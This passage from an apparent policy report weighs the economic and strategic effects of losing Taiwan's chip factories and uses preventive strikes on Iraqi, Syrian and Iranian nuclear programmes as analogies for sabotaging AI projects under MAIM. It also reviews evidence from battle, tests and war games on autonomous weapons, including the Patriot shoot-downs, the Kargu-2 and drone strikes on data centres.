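A war between the United States and China would reduce world output by an estimated $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year. The estimate comes from a model that combines a shortage of chips, a collapse in trade and a financial panic. It assumes that the war lasts a year, that neither country attacks the other's homeland, and that China stops exporting its own chips. The model makes production fall in line with chip supply because a product can't leave the factory without its chips. Supply-chain experts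 call such a part a "golden screw". In the model, output of advanced electronics outside China drops by 75%.

| Economy | War, first year | Blockade, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% (an assumption, from other wars) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The headline figure is the cost of a whole war, and most of that cost has nothing to do with AI. The blockade column's figure, nearly $6 trillion, is closer to the cost of losing the chips, because Bloomberg Economics attributes that loss largely to semiconductors. Stockpiles could make the actual loss smaller. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15%.

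War games suggest that a successful defence of Taiwan wouldn't keep its chip factories running. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran the same Chinese invasion 24 times with different assumptions. In most games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan kept China from taking the island, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the island was left "without electricity and basic services". The games tracked ships and troops rather than factories, so they can't show how many factories would survive.

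### A blockade

China could also blockade Taiwan without invading. The machines in the fabs would be undamaged, but they could lose power, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates close to half of its electricity from natural gas. In *Lights Out?* (2025), the same three researchers ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade. They found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with enough gas in storage for about ten days. Coal and oil would last longer, so Taiwan would still have some electricity after the gas ran out, but the government would have to ration it between homes, hospitals and fabs.

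The war with Iran caused a mild version of this problem in Taiwan in 2026 by disrupting gas shipments from the Gulf. TSMC said in April that the government had secured enough liquefied gas through at least May, and that the company had several suppliers and a reserve of helium, hydrogen and other special gases. It expected no disruption in the near term. Its sales rose in each of the next two quarters, so the precautions seem to have worked. But they relied on Taiwan being able to buy gas elsewhere and have it shipped in, which a blockade would prevent.

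Bloomberg Economics expects the rest of the world to use up its chip stocks within weeks of a full blockade. After the blockade ended, idle fabs could need months to resume exports, though rebuilding them would take far longer. Bloomberg Economics thinks a total blockade is unlikely, partly because it could easily turn into a war, and doubts that one would last the full year assumed in its model.

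### Destroying the factories to keep them from China

Some American strategists have suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip factories. The best-known version is *Broken Nest*, by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal and named after a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole when the nest falls. *Broken Nest* starts from the possibility that the United States can no longer stop an invasion by force, and argues that China's leaders should instead be made to expect that conquest would leave them worse off than the status quo. If Taiwan destroyed TSMC's plants as the invasion began, Chinese industry would lose chips that it can't make for itself. The paper argues that this threat has the advantage of not depending on America's willingness to fight.

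Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it couldn't produce advanced chips without foreign parts and equipment. In 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone else destroying Taiwan's facilities.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan needs chips for its own missiles, and that an embargo on chips to China would work better. The missile argument is the weaker one, because many missile chips are decades behind TSMC's best, as Kremniy El's products show, and other Taiwanese companies make older kinds. The embargo argument is much stronger, since it agrees with Chen's point that if an occupied fab can't run without ASML and its other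 suppliers, they can stop it by withholding their help.

China may also doubt the threat to destroy the factories, because semiconductors make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy and, once an invasion had started, destroying the factories would punish China without saving the island. McKinney and Harris suggest making the destruction automatic, which would make the threat more believable but would also mean that a false alarm could destroy the factories. China's leaders may also care about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Bloomberg Economics thinks they would be most likely to invade if they expected to lose the island permanently, in which case the threat of losing the factories might not deter them.

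### Switching machines off from abroad

A supplier could make the plants useless without destroying them. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if the island were invaded. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with partners in Europe, Japan and the United States.

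Switching the machines off remotely would deny China working factories, as the Broken Nest plan would, and the machines may be usable again if the invasion fails. But Chinese engineers could study the captured machines and might eventually copy some parts. For a company in California waiting for AI chips, the difference between the two plans would matter only after the war. A remote switch also creates a weakness in peacetime, because anyone who gained control of it could stop the factories without a physical attack.

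### Covert tampering

An attacker could instead leave the factory running but make it produce bad chips. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, lists tampering with chip factories among the quieter ways to slow a rival, but no state is well documented as having done this to an advanced fab. Two accidents at TSMC give a rough idea of how much disruption tampering could cause. In August 2018, a computer virus that came in with a new machine stopped several plants, and the company needed about three days to recover. In early 2019, a supplier's faulty chemical spoiled so many wafers that TSMC expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter, most of which it hoped to make up in the next.

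Both problems reduced output for days or weeks and left the factories intact. Engineers, who measure wafers throughout production, noticed that something was wrong. A saboteur, unlike a careless supplier, would try to avoid notice, so the accidents may understate the danger. But tampering severe enough to cut supply substantially would also be the easiest to detect. Tampering may be more worrying as a way to make customers doubt chips that have no defects.

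### Losing growth or losing computers

As an invented example, suppose a group of countries has 100 units of computing capacity installed and adds 100 units a year, 85 of them from Taiwan. In one case, it loses Taiwan's factories. In the other, it keeps the factories but an enemy destroys 30% of its data centres.

| | On the day | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 100 | 200 | 300 |
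| Taiwan's factories lost | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| 30% of data centres lost | 70 | 170 | 270 |

On the day of the attack, destroying the data centres causes a loss of 30 units, and destroying the factories causes none. The loss from the factories reaches 30 units after about four months and 170 after two years, while the loss from the data centres stays at 30. The data centres therefore matter more to an army that needs its AI this month, and the factories matter more in a race that lasts for years.

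The example leaves out some things that would change the figures. New chips need data centres with power, so an attack that also destroyed power connections could delay the recovery in the third row by years. Old chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. If owners retired a fifth of their stock each year, the total without Taiwan would fall to 91 after two years, less than they began with. In a shortage, owners would keep old chips as long as they could, so the total would probably be between 91 and 130.

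The loss would also do the most harm to whichever country was growing fastest. Suppose the United States has the 100 units in the example, and China has 20 and adds 15 a year from its own factories. With Taiwan's supply, after two years the United States has 300 units to China's 50, a lead of six to one. Without it, the lead is 130 to 50, less than three to one. China would suffer a deep recession, and its own factories would struggle without foreign materials. But it could still gain ground on the United States in AI if TSMC were destroyed, which is a problem for a plan that relies on that destruction to deter China.

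## Whether strikes stop a programme and whether the victim hits back

Losing chips or data centres can slow a country's AI work, but the case for threatening sabotage also depends on the delay lasting and the victim not starting a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal, MAIM, to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so attacks on nuclear programmes are an obvious source of evidence. The best-known cases are Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, the Stuxnet worm, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

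### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* says that Israeli agents had already set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Under MAIM, states are expected to rely mostly on covert sabotage of this sort, but Israel found that it wasn't enough and sent bombers two years later.

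According to Jeffrey Fields of the University of Southern California, Israel claimed that the raid set Iraq back by at least a decade. Former prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay. Part of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

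| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

These times assume that nobody interfered. Reiter calculates that Iraq would have had to move uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb, in front of French technicians who worked there every day. The extra fuel consumption would also have alerted France, which could have stopped supplying it.

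After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to hide the heat from their factories and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

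Reiter thinks the best defence of the raid comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Without the reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction), which proved very difficult. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq hadn't yet worked out how to build a usable bomb from either material.

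Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) agrees with Tamsett that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but finds that it also set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Ten years later, despite a lot of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, to December 1979, when he says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But he takes this from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several people familiar with the programme accused of lying or exaggerating, so Braut-Hegghammer's account looks more reliable on this point. The US government's Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also links the raid to Iraq's secret enrichment work.

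The programme's growth after the raid doesn't by itself prove that the raid caused it, since Iraq was fighting Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. Jafar's return to work three months after the raid is better evidence that it did. The 1991 Gulf War finally stopped the programme, but that war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and had little to do with Osirak. Jafar thought that without the war Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, people might now cite Osirak as a reason not to bomb reactors.

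Iraq did not attack Israel in return. It was already at war with Iran and could hardly fight another war. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991, but mainly to draw Israel into the Gulf War and split the coalition against Iraq.

### A Syrian reactor and a computer worm

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, apparently with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared away the rubble. As far as anyone knows, it never built another. It didn't retaliate either. Israel made that easier by not admitting to the raid until 2018, so President Assad never had to explain the loss to Syrians. This is the clearest success for a preventive strike, although the civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to tell whether Syria would have tried again.

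Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, think such strikes worked as well as they did because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place. Both countries also depended on foreign suppliers, and France refused to help Iraq after the raid. Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, hypothesises that much may also depend on how advanced the programme is. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed up. Syria's behaviour fits this hypothesis.

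The Stuxnet worm, reportedly created by America and Israel, damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz without an explosion. It got into the machines that controlled the centrifuges and changed their speed until some of them broke, while sending the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials later told the *New York Times* that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that this estimate was far too high, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the attack. Both could be partly right, since that capacity might have grown faster without the worm.

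Iran never announced a reprisal for Stuxnet. But in 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and hackers began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials blamed Iran for both. A leaked memo from the US National Security Agency described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme. If the memo is right, Iran retaliated about two years after Stuxnet, with cyberattacks on companies that had nothing to do with it. A government that discovered tampering in its AI models might also retaliate against an easier target than the laboratory responsible.

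### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Both countries went back to war with Iran in February 2026 and attacked nuclear sites again.

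Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reported that early intelligence and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggested a setback of perhaps only months. According to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed.

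Events since the first strikes don't settle the question. By August 2026, 14 months after those strikes, satellite pictures showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment, and its above-ground centrifuge workshops were still in ruins, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. But the estimates of months described what Iran could do, and Iran may have chosen not to do it. The physicist James Acton told reporters that Iran could probably produce a bomb in less than a year if it tried. The attackers also struck again after eight months, so nobody knows how fast Iran would have rebuilt without further attacks.

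There is some evidence that Iran chose to leave its main nuclear sites alone. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reports that by the end of May 2026 Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances that bombs had blocked at its underground missile bases, while the IAEA saw no activity at the main nuclear sites. Iran evidently had the equipment to dig, so it may have left the nuclear sites alone because it expected another attack there, which would support MAIM, or simply because it needed its missiles first.

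The strikes did not remove Iran's most valuable nuclear material, its highly enriched uranium. When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. According to Ynetnews, the stock would be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. In March 2026 Grossi said more than half of it was at Isfahan, and PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* concluded from satellite pictures that Iran had not yet recovered it.

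The attackers also know less about the programme than they did. Before the bombing, IAEA inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, and the agency had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. Since then, Iran hasn't let inspectors into any of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site near Natanz. Another buried site, described in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), may be only a missile base. The programme is therefore harder to monitor, but there is no evidence yet that it has grown, as Iraq's did.

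Iran hit back in June 2025, firing about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel and killing about 30 people. One missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, a leading Israeli research centre, which many Israelis saw as retaliation for the killing of Iran's scientists. Iran's response to the United States was much milder: it fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after a warning, and the fighting stopped the next day. That restraint was a poor guide to what Iran did eight months later, in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and Iran also struck targets in Gulf states that host American forces, including Amazon data centres.

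### What carries over to AI

No state has yet attacked anything to stop a bid for superintelligence, so these cases can inform the debate only by analogy. In some ways an AI project is harder to stop by force than a nuclear programme. A checkpoint saved late in a training run is like uranium enriched to 60%, because most of the work needed to finish the product has already been done. But Iran can't copy its uranium, and outsiders know roughly how much it has, whereas an attacker couldn't be sure of having destroyed every copy of a model.

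The attacker's main advantage is that AI chips are hard to replace. Iran can build its own centrifuges, whereas almost every country depends on a few foreign factories for AI chips. Iraq's dependence on France is the closer parallel. When France wouldn't replace the Osirak reactor, Iraq had to find another way to make bomb material, which was slower but much easier to hide. An AI developer that lost its chips and couldn't buy more would have good reason to look for training methods that needed fewer of them, and foreign spies would find those methods the hardest to detect.

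Skills survive in both cases unless the attacker kills the people who have them, as Israel tried to do in Iran. The United States and China have far more AI researchers than Iraq had nuclear scientists, and they already know how to build the most advanced models. If Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis is right, an attack is most likely to speed up a programme when the country is already that advanced. If Chinese missiles destroyed an American data centre, the president would find it much easier to get money from Congress for a crash programme.

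The value of a delay depends on what the attacker wants. If a country is six months behind and hopes to overtake its rival, a strike that costs the rival a year may be enough. A country that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether has to keep striking. If each strike delays a project by nine months, holding it back for six years takes eight strikes. If each strike has a 10% chance of starting a major war, the chance of avoiding one through all eight is about 43%. The attacker would do better to use the first delay to negotiate, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran in both 2025 and 2026 while Iran was in nuclear talks with Washington, as AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* notes. That gives other governments less reason to believe that negotiating will protect them.

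The loss of inspections in Iran is a particular problem for MAIM because, as Barnett and Scher note, MAIM depends on states being able to see each other's AI projects. If a country responds to a strike by expelling inspectors and moving its chips, its rivals will know less when they have to decide whether to strike again.

MAIM relies mainly on the threat of attack. After 1981, every government in the Middle East knew that Israel might bomb a suspicious reactor, but Syria built one anyway and hid it, and Iran put much of its enrichment underground. This is evidence that the threat affects how a determined government builds more than whether it builds. The evidence is biased, though, because a government that dropped its plans out of fear would probably have kept them secret.

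### Retaliation between countries that can hurt each other

Russia and Ukraine are the only two countries so far to have attacked each other's data centres. From late September 2026 Russia damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). Ukraine struck Yandex's data centre in Sasovo about two weeks later. "We hit back," President Zelensky told journalists, explicitly linking the attack to Russia's.

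This is good evidence that a country may answer an attack on its data centres in kind if it has the means. It's weaker evidence about what would happen in peacetime, because Russia and Ukraine had been at full-scale war for more than four years and were already bombing each other's power stations and factories. It's also unclear whether Ukraine's reply deterred Russia. Zelensky said Russia was still hitting Ukrainian data centres that day.

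Fear of retaliation has not usually protected nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and found that states will accept substantial costs if they feel threatened enough. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. But all of them were on countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them. The Soviet Union came close to attacking a nuclear-armed country in 1969, five years after China tested its first bomb. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

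Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that such attacks usually happen only between countries with a history of violent conflict. In 2012 they thought Israel was less likely to attack Iran than the news suggested, partly because the two had never fought a direct war. Israel and Iran exchanged missile strikes in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the following year, which fits the pattern. The United States and China haven't fought each other since the Korean War. A strike on one of their AI projects would therefore be more likely during a war over something else, such as Taiwan, than as a surprise in peacetime.

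Ukraine bombed Yandex's data centres even though Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none. Russia replied with conventional weapons, but by then it had been through years of strikes on its refineries and air bases and had got used to responding without nuclear weapons. The United States has no such experience of missiles landing on its own territory, and it hasn't said whether its 2018 warning of a possible nuclear response covers an attack on a data centre.

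## What autonomous weapons have done in battle, tests and war games

Armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets for decades, but almost all of these weapons attack missiles, aircraft or radars. There is far less evidence about weapons that search for people. The main sources are a report in which UN experts do not explicitly say that such a weapon killed anyone, and a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a test that may have killed two soldiers. No autonomous weapon is known to have started a war or carried out a massacre, so the evidence on escalation comes mostly from war games.

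### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired.

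On 2 April another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's software had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The soldiers readied their launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without anyone ordering an attack.

A software error led to the attacks on both the Tornado and the F/A-18, though a person approved only the attack on the Tornado. Human approval didn't prevent that attack because the soldiers had little to go on except the software's own classification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

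Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war and probably destroyed them all. Two of their 11 targets were therefore friendly aircraft, but the error rate per sighting appears tiny. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that the radars had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even if the software makes only one fatal mistake per million sightings, two million sightings will produce about two shoot-downs.

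### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel said that in 2020 forces loyal to Libya's government, with Turkish help, pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops using remotely piloted drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, government forces had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

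The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel never said a Kargu-2 acting alone had killed anyone. Many news outlets had reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" for Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, but some of the coverage took it to mean his soldiers.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the Red Cross's online casebook, reproduces several experts' doubts about whether the Kargu-2 drone was used autonomously in Libya. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 that way but said nobody knew whether anyone had. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to say what killed any particular soldier. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised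 software that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared, the company denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Press accounts put it in March 2020, when the government offensive began, but the panel's list of arms shipments gives 27 May as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2. Wreckage wouldn't show whether the drone had acted autonomously, because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like" one with a pilot. Better evidence would have to come from the drone's settings or from the people who launched it.

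The panel also listed an Israeli Harpy among the weapons sent to the government side. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and can circle for up to nine hours before it dives at an air-defence radar, so it fits the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon more clearly than the Kargu-2. The Harpy worries people less because civilians don't carry powerful radars, whereas image-recognition software might mistake a child for a soldier.

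### A test near Bakhmut

New Scientist published a more specific claim on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test about two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which their software found and attacked targets (SOFX, *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*). The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

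If the account is accurate, it is the clearest known case of software choosing people to kill, but it rests on Kokhanovskyy's word alone. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that he wants them changed, so he has a reason to show that his drones can target autonomously. Since there was no video, nobody saw the drones strike, and other weapons near the front could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023, a year earlier than his account implies. He also had reasons to keep quiet about a test that Ukraine's rules might not have allowed, which counts in favour of his account.

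The test doesn't show whether software can tell soldiers from civilians, because the software being tested wasn't meant to. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said.

Jan Egeland mentions a similar case in his foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. He writes that reports have documented at least one case in which a drone with AI on board "apparently selected a target without human oversight". He doesn't say which case he means, but it could be Kokhanovskyy's test or an attack by Russia's V2U, the drone that can reportedly choose its own targets. His statement doesn't add independent evidence, because he is relying on other people's reports.

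The harm from ordinary drones is much better documented. McAvoy and colleagues write that more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups have drones, which are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several conflicts. In Ukraine, UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Pilots usually steer these drones by live video, so many of the attacks probably happened because the pilot chose to attack a civilian or didn't check the target carefully enough.

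### Homing on a target after the link fails

The most common use of AI in attack drones is homing software that finishes an attack on a target the pilot has marked. The software follows the target's shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), improvements have increased the range at which it can recognise a target from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

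CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs six or seven drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs one or two. This roughly matches the report's statement that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine.

The reported improvement is believable, but its size is less certain. The figures come from CSIS interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and CSIS doesn't present them as the results of a controlled trial. The interviewees also expected a hit to fall within a "reasonable radius" and not on an exact point, which makes success easier. The earlier rate may have been low partly because many pilots were inexperienced, in which case better training would have closed some of the gap.

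Some reports from the front describe failures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of that year's output. Trench Art reports that the technology has since spread, with small Ukrainian attack drones getting AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones following in 2026.

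People still made the decision to attack in nearly all of these cases. CSIS found in 2025 that no system on the battlefield was yet fully autonomous. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. The same month, the weapons specialist McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had "not yet arrived", though she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. The V2U may already be an exception. The improved hit rates are therefore evidence that software helps drones hit targets a pilot has marked, but they provide little evidence of how much an army would gain by letting the drone pick the target.

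### The drones that struck data centres

The drones that hit data centres in 2026 were probably not the kind of autonomous weapon that people want to ban. Iran's usual long-range attack drones, such as the Shahed-136, fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch.

Russia jams the satellite navigation that Ukraine's long-range drones use, and a drone that has to estimate its position without it gradually goes off course. If the error grows by 1% of the distance flown, a drone will be five kilometres off after 500 kilometres and will miss even a very large data centre. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry has described a system that compares camera images of the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite pictures, so that the drone can correct its course. On the final approach,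 software analyses the video and takes over the steering.

Reports of the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank give little detail about how the drones navigated. Even if they used all of this technology, they would count as semi-autonomous, because a person had chosen each building beforehand. They would have been autonomous if Ukraine had sent them to an industrial district to attack anything that looked like a data centre. There is no sign that Ukraine did this. It would have had little reason to, because the addresses of large data centres are easy to find and the buildings can look like warehouses from the air.

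### Mass attacks so far

Stuart Russell and others fear that swarms of small autonomous drones could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. Nobody has attacked a city with such a swarm, and CSIS found that real swarming was still limited to small experiments in 2025. The closest comparisons are large attacks by drones that mostly flew to fixed targets or had human pilots.

| Attack | Drones | Reported result |
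|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 170, plus some 150 missiles | Israel said that it and its allies stopped 99% of everything fired, including all the drones |
| Ukraine on Russian air bases, June 2025 (Operation Spiderweb) | 117, launched from lorries near the bases | Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft; American officials estimated about 20 |
| Russia on Ukraine, September 2025 | 810, including decoys, plus 13 missiles | Ukraine said it shot down or jammed 747 drones (92%); at least four people died |

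The interception rates come from the defenders, who had reason to overstate them. Still, the September attack, then the largest of the war, killed about one person for every 200 drones. At that rate, an attacker would need about 20 million drones to kill 100,000 people, roughly the number who died at Hiroshima. The comparison is partly unfair to Russell, because the drones he describes would look for people, whereas Russia aimed most of its drones at buildings and power equipment, and many residents were in shelters.

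A high interception rate might also fall in a much larger attack. Suppose a country can stop 750 drones in a night before it runs out of ammunition and crews. It would stop 93% of an attack by 810 drones, letting 60 through, but only 9% of an attack by 8,100, letting 7,350 through. A real defender would add guns and cheap interceptor drones as the attacks grew, so the outcome would depend largely on which side could expand faster.

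Operation Spiderweb is a better guide to the kind of attack Russell fears. Lorries brought small drones so close to their targets that the defences had almost no time to react, although Ukraine reportedly spent more than a year preparing the attack with 117 drones. An attacker who smuggled a few thousand drones into a city might face hardly any defences. These cases suggest that a massacre by drone is feasible, but that killing as many people as a nuclear bomb would be very difficult with the drones armies have used so far.

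### War games with automated forces

Scharre's "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, has not happened. The closest real incident took place in Iraq the day after the Tornado was lost. An American F-16's warning equipment indicated that a radar had locked on to the plane, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. One machine's routine behaviour set off another machine's alarm and led to an attack that neither side wanted. But a pilot decided to fire, and the two sides were allies who could clear up the mistake within hours.

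In a RAND war game described by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. Some used this choice as a signal to opponents, who have more reason to believe a threat if they know the weapons will fire automatically. Automatic firing also leaves less time to correct a mistake, and in the game the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

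Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. If a commander orders ships to turn back as a gesture of goodwill, the other side's software may not respond if it checks only for threats. The researchers thought crewed ships and aircraft might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

This was a single exploratory game. Its designers had to decide how the automated weapons would behave, because nobody has seen two forces armed with them fight each other. The players also knew that no one would die. The game makes accidental escalation more believable but can't be used to estimate how often it would happen.

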